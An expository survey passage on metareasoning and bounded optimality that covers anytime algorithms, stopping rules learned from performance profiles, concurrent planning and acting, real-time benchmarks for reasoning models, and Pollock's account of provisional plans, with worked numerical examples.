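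Russell and Subramanian construct programs that are provably bounded-optimal for a simple class of machines, with automated mail sorting as their example. For more complex systems they relax the requirement. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on hard enough problems, it would do as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. This gives designers a reason to stop refining a program, but the definition doesn't limit the factor, so a program that needs a machine a thousand times faster could meet it and still be useless in practice.

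### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

A stopping rule set in advance works best with a program that can stop at any moment. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for procedures that return some answer however much time they get. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025), which applies the idea to detecting objects in images, requires the program to be interruptible, meaning that it has a valid answer whenever someone stops it, and monotone, meaning that the answer improves with time.

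Tabu search is an anytime algorithm because it keeps a copy of the best plan found so far. Without the copy, an interruption in the four-stop example could have left the van with a 47 km route instead of the 41 km one.

Some programs must be given their running time in advance. A designer can make such a program interruptible by running it for one minute, then restarting it with two minutes, then four, then eight. If someone interrupts it just before the eight-minute run ends, nearly fifteen minutes have passed and the longest finished run took four. The elapsed time is always less than four times the length of the last finished run, so a machine four times as fast would make up the loss. Russell and Subramanian use the same idea in what they call universal programs, which are asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the deadline.

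The rule also needs a performance profile, a record of how good the answer tends to be after each amount of running time. Dean and Boddy used these profiles to plan how long a program should run, and Shlomo Zilberstein and Stuart Russell later combined the profiles of separate components into profiles for whole systems. The firm could build its own by logging the best plan's cost every minute on a hundred evenings and averaging the results.

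Suppose quality runs from 0 for the first plan to 1 for the best plan the search would ever reach, and the profile shows an average quality of 1 − e^(−t/10) after *t* minutes. If each minute costs 0.01, the net value of stopping at *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/10) − 0.01*t*

This is highest when the gain from another minute has fallen to the cost of a minute, so that e^(−t/10)/10 = 0.01 and *t* = 10 ln 10, or about 23 minutes. Quality is then 0.9, and the net value is 0.67. If each minute costs 0.02, the best time falls to 10 ln 5, or about 16 minutes, with a quality of 0.8 and a net value of 0.48. Each doubling of the cost takes about seven minutes off the best time, until a minute costs 0.1 and the firm should use the first plan.

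| Stopping time in minutes, at 0.01 a minute | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 23 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Someone who guesses 30 minutes loses only 0.02 compared with the best time. Using two more minutes loses the same amount, so spending three minutes calculating the exact answer would lose more than the guess does. This makes the regress much less of a problem in practice. Running the search at all is worth 0.67, finding the exact stopping time is worth about 0.02, and finding the best way to calculate that time must be worth even less, so almost any rule will do after one or two levels.

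A profile also helps in choosing between programs. *AnytimeYOLO* points out that a program that quickly reaches acceptable quality may later fall behind another. Suppose a faster program has a quality of 0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/3)), which never exceeds 0.8. If each minute subtracts 0.005 from the value, the slow program is better, with a net value of 0.80 against 0.73. At 0.01 a minute the two tie at 0.67, and at 0.02 the fast one is better, with 0.58 against 0.48.

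Choosing a solver also takes time, but perhaps not much. *Automatic Algorithm Selection for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization with Given Computational Time Limits* (2023) describes a program trained to pick a solver for each problem and time limit. On a scale where lower is better, its best version scored 0.525 when the researchers ignored selection time and 0.532 when they counted it.

### Fixing the time or watching the search

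A timer stops the program after 23 minutes every evening, regardless of its progress. With monitoring, the program instead checks its progress during the run and decides whether to continue. The benefit depends on how individual runs differ from the average. The table compares three possibilities, assuming a time penalty of 0.01 a minute and checks that take no time.

| What individual runs look like | Best fixed time | With monitoring |
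|---|---|---|
| All follow the curve 1 − e^(−t/10) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half are four times as fast as the other half | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Quality stays at 0, then jumps to 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

If every run follows the profile, checking shows nothing that the firm didn't already know.

In the second row, the 10 in the formula becomes 5 on easy evenings and 20 on hard ones. After five minutes, quality is 0.63 on an easy evening and 0.22 on a hard one, so a program that checks then can stop at about 15 minutes on the easy evening and 32 on the hard one. The best single stopping time for both is about 21 minutes. Monitoring gains 0.03 over a timer set to that, so if telling the evenings apart took four minutes, a bounded-optimal program would use the timer.

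In the last row, the search has about a one-in-ten chance of success in each minute, however long it has already run. The average over many runs is the same curve as in the first row, but the best policy is different. The program should continue until it succeeds and then stop. That takes ten minutes on average and yields 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, which is 0.23 more than a designer could get using only the average curve.

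Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) developed a monitoring method that accounts for this variation, how the value of an answer changes with time, how well the monitor can estimate the current answer's quality, and how much computing time the checks take. In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), they calculate the stopping rule by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end as with the two-part plan. Before the evening starts, the delivery firm can compare stopping with continuing for each check and each level of quality, and store the better choice in a table. During the search, the program only has to look up the choice for the current time and quality, which takes almost no computing time.

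Designers face the same choice with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) cut these models off partway and made them answer. Accuracy was generally lower when the interruption came earlier, so most models behaved like anytime algorithms. One exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on some mathematics and programming tasks when interrupted late than when allowed to finish.

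*MetaCtrl* (2026) distinguishes methods that set a model's reasoning budget before it starts from methods that stop once the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold. It proposes a controller that reads the reasoning as it develops and can let the model continue, prompt it to be brief, steer it towards the solution, or end the reasoning.

In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a controller monitors the reasoning and can accept an intermediate answer and cancel the rest. Over 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, while the number of correct answers fell from 654 to 652. The researchers also let the cancelled runs continue to see what stopping had lost. The controller had accepted 25 wrong answers, and further reasoning corrected only two of them.

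### Learning when to stop from past runs

The firm's table needs probabilities for how quality changes from one check to the next, and past searches can supply them. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) does this for motion planning, where a program looks for a path that a robot can follow without hitting anything. It scales quality *q* and time *t*, and scores a run that stops with them as

*wq* − (1 − *w*)*t*

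where *w* is the weight on quality. It then estimates from earlier runs how likely each level of quality is to lead to each higher level, and calculates the best rule for those estimates.

A search's current quality and elapsed time don't always predict how much it will improve. Two searches might both have a quality of 0.6 after ten minutes, but one reached it eight minutes ago and the other is still rising. An agent using a table that records only quality and time would make the same decision for both. *Learning When to Quit* reports that the history of a run can improve the forecast.

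An agent may not know how good its current plan is. A program can add up the length of a route, but when a plan's outcome is uncertain, estimating its average result may take a long time. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) designed a controller for this case in *Stop! Planner Time*. Its inputs are a few features of the planning program, such as how many trials it has run, and a short description of the problem. In their racetrack problems, the description includes the car's top speed and the probability that it fails to accelerate.

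At each step, the controller can send the current plan for execution or continue planning, and it can change the planning program's settings to favour quick or thorough results. It learns by trial and error on many practice problems. Whenever it stops, a simulation estimates the cost of carrying out the plan, and the controller adjusts its behaviour to reduce the combined cost of planning and execution. Nearly all the computing happens in training, and running the trained controller takes little. Budd and colleagues stress this because it is counterproductive to spend longer deciding whether to think than thinking.

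*Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) is about a robot that has several outline plans and one deadline. Before it can carry out an outline, the robot has to work out the detailed movements. It must finish both steps by the deadline, but it doesn't know how long either will take.

In the example, the deadline is five steps away, and each movement takes either one or ten steps to execute, with equal probability. Outline 3 has one movement, which takes three steps to plan, so it succeeds half the time. Outlines 1 and 2 each have two movements and share the first. The shared movement takes either one or four steps to plan, with equal probability, and each second movement takes one step to plan. The best policy spends one step planning the shared movement.

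- With probability 1/4, the robot finishes planning it within that step and it turns out to be a fast movement. The robot can then try both second movements, and at least one is fast with probability 3/4.
- Otherwise, the robot switches to outline 3, which still succeeds half the time.

The total is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.5625, compared with 0.5 for starting with outline 3. Sung and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, using the same packing problem as Conitzer and Sandholm.

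The approximation, DP_Rerun, calculates the probability of finishing on time for each outline if the robot worked on that outline alone. It gives one step to the outline with the highest probability, observes the result, and recalculates. The researchers compared it with other methods on five small test problems and two simulated robot tasks. Methods that needed probabilities used ones learned from earlier runs. Each score is the share of 100 runs that met the deadline.

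| Method | Five small problems | Crossing offices | Moving objects to a worktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP_Rerun | 0.67 to 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Same calculation, done only once | 0.33 to 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Outline with the shortest average time | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.71 to 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 to 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Taking turns | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

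Monte Carlo tree search estimates the best policy by simulating many possible futures. It scored best on every small problem but fell far behind on the robot tasks, where it averaged 21 and 45 seconds of computing, which was still too little. It would have done even worse if the scores counted the time a method spends allocating effort. DP_Rerun needed only 10 to 20 millionths of a second on the small problems.

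Recalculating made the largest difference on two of the small problems, where it raised the success rate from 0.35 to 0.67 and from 0.33 to 0.70. In those cases, a robot that committed to one outline could be unable to finish it on time. On the robot tasks, DP_Rerun's lead over the simpler rules is too small to be certain, because each score has a margin of error of about 0.09.

Budd and colleagues' 2024 controller does all its planning before the agent moves. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) extends it to agents that alternate between planning and acting. For example, a robot in a radioactive building should stop to plan where radiation is low, then cross the dangerous areas without pausing. A robot that can't open doors should wait to see whether a door is open before planning a route through it. The new controller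 learns when and where to plan as well as how. In two sets of test problems, it outperformed fixed and adaptive controllers for this kind of planning, as well as the 2024 controller.

### Signs that a profile is wrong

A learned stopping rule works well only when new problems resemble the ones it was learned from. Suppose the delivery firm adds vans, so searches take twice as long to reach the same quality and the 10 in the profile should now be 20. The timer still stops the search at 23 minutes, when the quality is 0.68 instead of the expected 0.90. The search is still gaining 0.016 a minute at that point, while each minute of delay loses only 0.01, so it stops too early. If the firm had instead lost vans and the number should be 5, the gain would have fallen to 0.002 a minute by then, and the search would have run too long.

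The firm can therefore check the profile without knowing the best possible plan, by comparing the euros saved in the last few minutes before stopping with the cost of those minutes. The two should be about equal over a month, though they may differ on a single evening because savings are irregular. In this example, the out-of-date profile loses 0.02 when searches have become slower and 0.04 when they have become faster.

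It is harder to see what would have happened after the timer went off. Budd and colleagues point out that real planning programs rarely improve in a smooth curve of shrinking gains. A search may make no progress for half an hour and then find a completely different kind of route. If the firm always stops at 23 minutes, its records will never contain such a jump, and the profile will seem correct. The firm can fix this by printing the routes as usual and letting the search run on overnight once a week. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the only extra expense is electricity.

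Some errors can't be detected from the search itself. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of planning with learned models of the world, constructs pairs of problems in which the planner's own measure of cost falls in exactly the same way, but the best stopping points differ. A rule based only on that measure stops at the same point in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. The firm's program would have this problem if its map were out of date in some districts and accurate in others. The calculated costs could be identical on two evenings, and the firm would discover the difference only after the drivers came back and it compared their hours and fuel with the plan.

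## Acting before the situation changes

While the delivery firm's program searches for routes, the loading crew waits at a cost of €30 an hour, but the parcels and streets stay much the same. In many other decisions, the situation changes during the analysis. A train leaves, another buyer takes the flat, or traffic builds up on the planned route. The agent then has to consider how waiting changes its options, as well as the money and computing time the analysis uses.

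If waiting a minute lowers the value of a plan by 2, the agent should keep analysing only while it expects the next minute of analysis to add more than 2. Suppose the plan is worth 100, and analysis would add 6 in the first minute, 3 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The agent should analyse for two minutes and then act, with a plan worth 100 + 6 + 3 − 4 = 105. A third minute would reduce the plan's value to 104.5. Like the one-step rule for computations, this rule can stop an agent too early when analysis improves the plan only after several minutes.

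### How delay lowers the value of a plan

An agent deciding whether to keep analysing should count the loss from waiting one more minute, which can be very different from the average loss per minute. Suppose an option is worth 60 more than any alternative and expires in six minutes. Waiting loses nothing for the first five minutes and 60 in the sixth. An agent that spreads the loss evenly will count 10 a minute. If each minute of analysis adds 4, that agent acts at once and misses five minutes of analysis that would have added 20 without any loss. If each minute adds 12, it is still analysing when the option expires.

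Often nobody knows when an option will expire. The expected loss from waiting one more period is the chance that the option disappears in that period, multiplied by how much better it is than the next best. If a flat is worth €20,000 more to a buyer than any other, and there is a 5% chance each day that someone else takes it, a day's delay loses €1,000 on average. Another day of surveys makes sense only if the buyer expects to gain more than €1,000 from it.

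A plan can also go stale when the situation changes so that the plan no longer fits, even though the agent can still carry it out. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a test of language models that make ongoing decisions inside other software, gives the example of a call centre that must pause its recorder while a customer reads out card details. A program that always decides correctly, but *L* seconds late, has the wrong decision in force for about *L* seconds after every change.

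Suppose a careful program makes the right decision 98% of the time and takes six seconds, while a quick one makes the right decision 85% of the time and takes half a second. If the right decision changes every 30 seconds, and the old one is wrong until the program replaces it, the careful program has the right decision in place about 78% of the time and the quick one about 84%. If it changes every five minutes, the figures are 96% and 85%. The careful program can therefore be too slow for one job and the better choice for another. In the benchmark's tests, switching off a model's reasoning helped only when the model could still judge well without it. Without reasoning, Terra scored 55.5%, while Luna fell to 30.9%.

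### Doing nothing is an action

An agent that stops to think is still doing something. A drone must use power to hold its position against gravity and wind, or it will drift. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of language models in live video games, points out that the game keeps running with the previous control still active while a model prepares its response, so Mario may keep moving towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump.

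Lin and colleagues' account of metareasoning allows for the situation to change while the agent thinks. Their agent can think only by choosing a special "no operation" action. Depending on the problem, this action may leave the agent where it is or let a wave carry it somewhere else. When deciding whether to keep thinking, the agent therefore has to consider where it will be afterwards as well as how much its plan will improve.

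In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a grid on which wind moves it whenever it thinks. The wind over most of the grid pushes it away from the goal, so the best policy involves very little thinking. Thinking for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was close to the best possible. The researchers' own method did well in many runs but got stuck in others. It estimated the value of thinking from recent improvements to its plan, and in a square it had never seen it had no record of these, so it thought for another round. Meanwhile the wind carried it to another unfamiliar square, where it did the same. When the researchers added a wind along the top edge that blew towards the goal, the method did much better, because the agent could recover from thinking too long.

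Choosing where to plan can also help, as with the robot in the radioactive building. In another of Lin and colleagues' tests, both planning and moving were penalised about ten times as heavily at the starting point as elsewhere. A rule that did all its planning at the start performed very badly. Their method planned for one round, moved away and did the rest of its planning where the penalty was lower.

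The designer often decides what happens when no decision arrives in time. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) includes a simulated conveyor on which a default replaces any late decision. A better decision-maker would not have helped after the deadline, because the default had already taken effect. If an agent will often be late, improving the default may therefore help more than improving the agent.

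### Leaving before the plan is complete

So far, the agent has finished its analysis before acting, but many actions take time, and the agent can go on planning while it carries them out. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter with the example of a traveller who has to reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes. The traveller can go by train or taxi, but hasn't yet worked out the last step of either journey.

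| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | in 6 minutes | whenever the traveller calls |
| Known steps | 22-minute ride | 2-minute call, 20-minute ride |
| Last step | nothing (probability 0.8) or a 10-minute bus (0.2) | payment taking 1 minute (0.5) or 10 minutes (0.5) |
| Planning still to do | 8 minutes | 4 minutes (0.5) or 8 minutes (0.5) |

Suppose first that the traveller has to complete a plan before leaving. The traveller can't catch the train, because planning that journey takes eight minutes and the train leaves in six. A taxi journey takes 23 minutes if payment is quick, so the traveller has to call by minute seven. If payment is slow, the journey takes 32 minutes and can't succeed. The taxi therefore works only if planning takes four minutes and payment takes one, and the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing the planning time equally between train and taxi would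 certainly fail, because neither plan would be ready in time.

Now suppose the traveller may leave first and plan on the way. The best policy has two steps.

1. **Work on the taxi plan for four minutes.** With probability 0.25, the traveller finishes it and finds that payment is quick. The traveller calls the taxi and arrives at minute 27.
2. **Otherwise, board the train and plan the rest of the journey there.** The train arrives at minute 28, long after the eight minutes of planning are over. With probability 0.8 there is no bus to take, and the traveller is on time.

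The total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

Boarding the train without thinking about the taxi would succeed with probability 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from leaving without a complete plan. Spending four minutes on the taxi plan adds the remaining 0.05 and doesn't cause the agent to miss the train, which is still at the platform.

If the limit is 25 minutes, the train always arrives too late. The taxi can still arrive in time if payment is quick, but only if the traveller calls it within two minutes, and completing a plan takes at least four. A traveller who insists on a complete plan will therefore be late, while one who calls the taxi immediately and finds out about payment on the way will arrive in time with probability 0.5.

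Starting early can rule out other plans. If the traveller boards the train and then learns that the terminals are far apart, it is too late to take the taxi. Elboher and colleagues therefore model an action as eliminating every plan that doesn't begin with it. They prove that when the agent knows the latest time at which each plan can still succeed, at least one optimal schedule is "lazy". It delays each action as long as it can without making the plan late, and uses the time before then to plan. Acting earlier would eliminate alternatives without any benefit. A real traveller should leave some margin, since the proof assumes that the agent knows exactly how long each action takes.

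Finding the best mixture of planning and acting is NP-hard, so Elboher and colleagues tested approximations on a sliding-tile puzzle with a deadline. As they made each move slower, methods that had to finish a plan before moving succeeded less often, while methods that could move during the search held up better. One simple method of the second kind chooses which plan to work on next and makes a move only if that plan would otherwise become too late to carry out. It succeeded slightly less often than the best methods but needed far less computing, which matters when time spent deciding also counts.

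### When to take the first step

Elboher and colleagues' model relies on good estimates of how likely each plan is to succeed. Planning programs rarely have them early in a search. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, observe that a bad estimate does little damage if it only directs the search to the wrong place, since it wastes a little computing. If it makes the agent act, the mistake can be fatal. They therefore ask two questions before each action:

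- Does acting now give a higher chance of success than planning on without acting?
- Is there any computation worth doing first, because its result might change which action to take?

The agent should act only if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

Take their example of a robot making dinner, with some invented figures. It can boil water for pasta, which has a 0.6 probability of working, or heat the oven for a roast, which has a 0.5 probability. If it planned the whole meal before starting anything, dinner would probably be late, and its chance of success would be 0.3. Boiling the water now gives it a better chance, so the first answer is yes.

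But a minute of planning would show whether the pasta will work. Suppose the delay lowers either meal's chance of success by 0.05. If the pasta will work, the robot boils the water and succeeds with probability 0.95. If not, it heats the oven and succeeds with probability 0.45. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75, compared with 0.6 if it boils the water at once, so it should plan first. If dinner were so close that the delay lowered each chance by 0.25 instead, the overall chance would be 0.55, and the robot should boil the water at once.

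A real planner can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so Coles and colleagues' program uses rough versions of both tests. It takes an action only when the estimated gain in the chance of success exceeds a threshold and it has spent at least ten steps of search on plans that begin with that action. If an action looks promising but the program has barely explored it, the program concentrates its search on plans that begin with it.

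They tested the program on simulated problems from a robot logistics competition, with one, two or three robots. They compared it with a version of the same planner that had to finish its plan before any robot moved. They measured time in steps of search, so they could simulate processors of different speeds. Acting early helped most on slow processors, where the other version often ran out of time, and helped less as processors got faster. With an infinitely fast processor, an agent would do best to find a complete plan before acting.

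Acting early can do harm on a fast processor. When the researchers reduced the minimum exploration from ten steps to one, the version that never acted early solved more problems at the higher speeds. The program had been committing robots to actions it had hardly examined, at speeds that left it time to wait. The same thing happened with two robots in a separate test without the rule for concentrating the search. An agent therefore needs some idea of how much time pressure it is under, and Coles and colleagues left detecting this automatically to future work. Their robots were also simulated, and every action took exactly as long as expected. They tried a second set of problems in which a small robot made office deliveries, but nearly every version solved nearly all of them.

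Later work on robots extends the idea of planning during an action. *PACE* (2026) has a robot reason about what to do next while it carries out its current action. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that plan several movements at a time. A robot that commits to more movements has longer to compute the next group, but its last movements are based on older observations. The method therefore chooses both how many movements to commit to and how much to compute, rather than setting each separately.

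### Language models in games that keep moving

Reasoning models usually work on tasks that stay the same while they reason, such as mathematics problems. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to test models on tasks that keep changing. Its three games involve crossing a road through traffic, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner. Each game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has decided what to do. If it hasn't, the snake keeps going in the same direction and the cook stands idle.

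The researchers compared three agents built from DeepSeek models. A planning agent used the reasoning model R1 and reasoned for as long as it needed. A fast agent used V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. The third, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel. Its slow thread kept working on a long-term plan, while its fast thread chose each move based on the latest state of the game and whatever the slow thread had written so far.

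| Tokens before the game moves on | Planning agent | Fast agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

Scores are averages over the three games, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, mostly because its plans were out of date. In one game, the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, then crashed into a wall by following a plan made for its earlier position. The fast agent failed in the opposite way, by going for the nearest food and trapping itself three steps later. Its scores didn't depend on time pressure, but they fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

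AgileThinker wasn't always the best choice. In the snake game at the slowest speed, the planning agent scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83, so the fast thread hurt performance when there was plenty of time. Wen and colleagues also tested a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, on hard games. At 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39, slightly below the 0.42 that the fast agent scored alone, apparently because the slow thread had too little time to contribute much.

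The researchers checked that the results also held on a real clock, but they allowed six minutes per step because the models took about that long to produce 8,000 tokens. Few real situations stay unchanged for that long between moves. The games are also simple, and R1 and V3 are now old models, so the results are better evidence about the designs than about what current models can do.

### Training a model to answer in time

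AgileThinker's designer decides in advance how to divide each step between fast and slow thinking. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single model to decide for itself when to think and when to move. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on versions of the snake game and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. It learned by reinforcement learning, playing many games and adjusting towards whatever earned more reward. The training had three parts:

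- **Live games.** The game kept moving while the model reasoned, so thinking too long lost reward.
- **Fresh observations.** Each new state of the game went into the model's reasoning as soon as it occurred, so the model could change its mind partway through.
- **Gradual pressure.** Training started with 1,600 tokens per update of the game and became faster in stages until it reached the target speed.

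The researchers added these one at a time to a model trained on games that paused until it acted. The table shows the average share of the available reward that the model earned in the snake game, on tasks it had practised and on one it had not. The column headings give the number of tokens per update.

| Training | Practised, 200 | Practised, 100 | Practised, 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
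|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Live games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| With fresh observations | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With gradual pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practising on live games made the largest difference at every speed. Fresh observations helped most at the slowest speed, perhaps because a model with only 50 tokens has little time to use them. Gradual pressure helped most on practised tasks at the two faster speeds. On the new task at the fastest speed, it raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.60.

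Schneider and colleagues measured how much reward each method lost across both games when the token allowance fell from 400 to 50. The fully trained model lost 18% on practised tasks and 31% on new ones. A model trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning for each move lost 43% and 54%. AgileThinker, built from the same small model, lost 60% and 52%, and the model trained on games that wait lost at least 97% on every task.

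The models also failed in different ways. On a Frogger task they hadn't practised, where the frog has to cross the road and return, the model trained on waiting games never made a bad move at 50 tokens, but it lost every game because a car hit the frog while it was thinking. The model with a fixed cap always moved in time, but 76% of its games ended in a bad move. The fully trained model won 69% of its games, lost 19% by thinking too long and lost 12% by moving badly. A fixed cap prevents lateness by making the agent act at the same point in easy and hard positions, and the fully trained model did better by varying how long it thought.

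These results come from one small model and two simple games, with time measured in tokens. Training ended at the same speed as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would cope with a much faster game than it had trained for. Increasing time pressure gradually also requires an environment that the trainer can slow down, which is easy in a simulation but impossible on a real road.

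### What the newest models do on a live clock

Much stronger models have the same weakness. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested several on 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but it passed only 9% of the games at normal speed. It passed 57% when the games ran 64 times slower, and 75% when each game paused until it acted. So it could work out what to do in most of the games, but usually not fast enough to pass them at normal speed.

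More reasoning helped little when Astra had to react quickly. The researchers made a second version of each game that didn't require quick reactions. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58% to 66% on those versions, but only from 8% to 9% on the live games.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 50 tasks, including live auctions, ticket sales and games. The best of 12 models succeeded 44% of the time on a real clock. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it was thinking, and 14% when it didn't. To separate the model's choices from the speed of the computers running it, the researchers also tried a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens. Opus 5 then completed 30%, so faster computers would have solved only part of the problem. Speed alone wasn't enough either,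 since one model that usually responded in under a second succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks.

In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. They acted about every 0.9 seconds, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, however, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time and Astra 52.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. A slower agent can therefore beat a faster one if most of the work is reading the instructions.

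Anyone choosing a model for live work should test it with the clock running while it decides. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* warns that a test which pauses for each decision could rank a slow, careful agent above a fast one that would do better in practice.

A slow agent can also write a program to act for it. In the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, R1 wrote good programs for crossing the road, where a short search of possible moves is enough. Its programs for the snake game looked only a few moves ahead and scored at most 0.23. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, it wrote scripts that monitored the screen and acted between its responses. For the moving keyboard, a script found each key by comparing images and clicked it within a fifth of a second. Astra's pass rate on the live games rose from 9% to 31%.

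## Committing to a plan and deciding when to reconsider it

The delivery firm's optimizer prints its routes at eight in the evening, but the firm can still change them the next morning if a bridge closes or a customer cancels. An agent that acts on its best plan so far can keep analysing and switch later if it finds a better one. It has to decide how often to stop and look, because each search takes time away from carrying out its current plan.

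### Adopting plans provisionally

Pollock's first argument against waiting for the best plan is that an agent such as his office robot could always improve a plan by adding another errand. His second is that the search for plans never ends. An agent such as a planetary rover knows little about the world, and it never finishes drawing every relevant conclusion and checking every way its plan could fail. Even if a best plan existed, the rover could never be sure it had found it. It therefore has to act on the "best plans found to date" and treat each one as provisional. If it learns along the way that sand of a certain colour is loose and powdery, it may have to abandon a route that was sensible the day before.

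Pollock's rule for revising plans applies to the agent's master plan of existing decisions, *M*. A change *C* can remove plans from *M* as well as add them. The agent should make the change if

EV(*M* after change *C*) > EV(*M*)

where EV is expected value. An agent with no plans yet compares its first plan with doing nothing.

In one of Pollock's examples, a robot truck plans to refuel at one station and then discovers a cheaper one. If it only added a plan to refuel at the cheaper station, it would drive to both, although it can fill its tank only once, so the change must also delete the first plan. Suppose the cheaper station saves €6, but the truck is already on its way to the first one and turning round would use €8 of fuel. Switching would then lower the value of the master plan, so the truck should carry on.

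Pollock distinguishes this rule from Simon's satisficing. The delivery firm's satisficer would keep its €2,460 plan even if someone later showed it one for €2,300. It would also refuse a plan for €2,600, which is over its limit, even if the only alternative was leaving every parcel in the depot. Pollock's agent would accept the €2,600 plan, since delivering the parcels is better than doing nothing, and replace it if a cheaper one turned up.

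A rover can't rebuild its whole master plan whenever it has a new idea. Pollock suggests that it should assume a new plan will add its own value to the master plan, then look for conflicts and repair them. For example, a drilling job and a long drive might each be fine alone but drain the battery together. The rover could fix this by recharging in between. Pollock calls this part of his proposal speculative and had not yet built a program that worked this way. In his book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he likewise says that agents should find "good master plans, and improve them as better ones come along".

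### Whether agents can still choose the best

*Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target. The best reply is that an agent can still aim for the best of the options it has thought of. These options are finite in number and include keeping the current plan, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

This makes a difference when several improvements are available at once. Suppose the truck learns of three other stations, which would save €2, €5 and €9. Pollock's rule permits switching to any of them, because each would improve the master plan. If the truck takes the €2 saving and has to turn off the motorway at once, it may never be able to switch to a better station. An agent that picks the best option on its list saves €9. Pollock says that the better of two additions is the one that adds more value,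 so he and his critics disagree less than the title *Against Optimality* suggests.

The reply doesn't help the maximizer, because the best plan on a list may be far from the best plan possible. It also doesn't specify how long the agent should spend adding to the list.

In some very large problems, including one of Pollock's own, it is easy to prove which plan is best. A table holds 300 blocks, each with an even chance of being greasy. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one, and each block removed pays $100. The agent can push 300 times and can pay $1 between pushes to look at the table.

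The best plan is to push every button once and never look. A first push succeeds with probability 0.55, so it is worth $53. A block that is still there after one push must be greasy, so a second push is worth only $8. So no plan can beat 300 first pushes, which are worth $15,900 on average. The problem has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible states, yet everyone Pollock tried it on quickly found this plan. None of the planning programs he had surveyed could find it. He uses the example to show that an agent needn't plan for every situation that might arise.

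Adam Morton raises a different objection in his review of *Thinking about Acting*. Pollock's agent evaluates small plans carefully but examines the overall direction they serve much less closely. Morton finds no justification for this balance, because efficient procedures may not be efficient in combination. He also points out that people make slips, and that a routine that saves memory and time may be harder to follow correctly.

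### Plans as limits on what needs thinking about

Pollock's rule tells an agent whether to make a change once it has estimated the change's value. But making the estimate takes time, and an agent that did it for every new idea would get little else done. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that a major role of plans is to limit how much more reasoning an agent has to do. (Martha Pollack is a computer scientist and John Pollock was a philosopher.)

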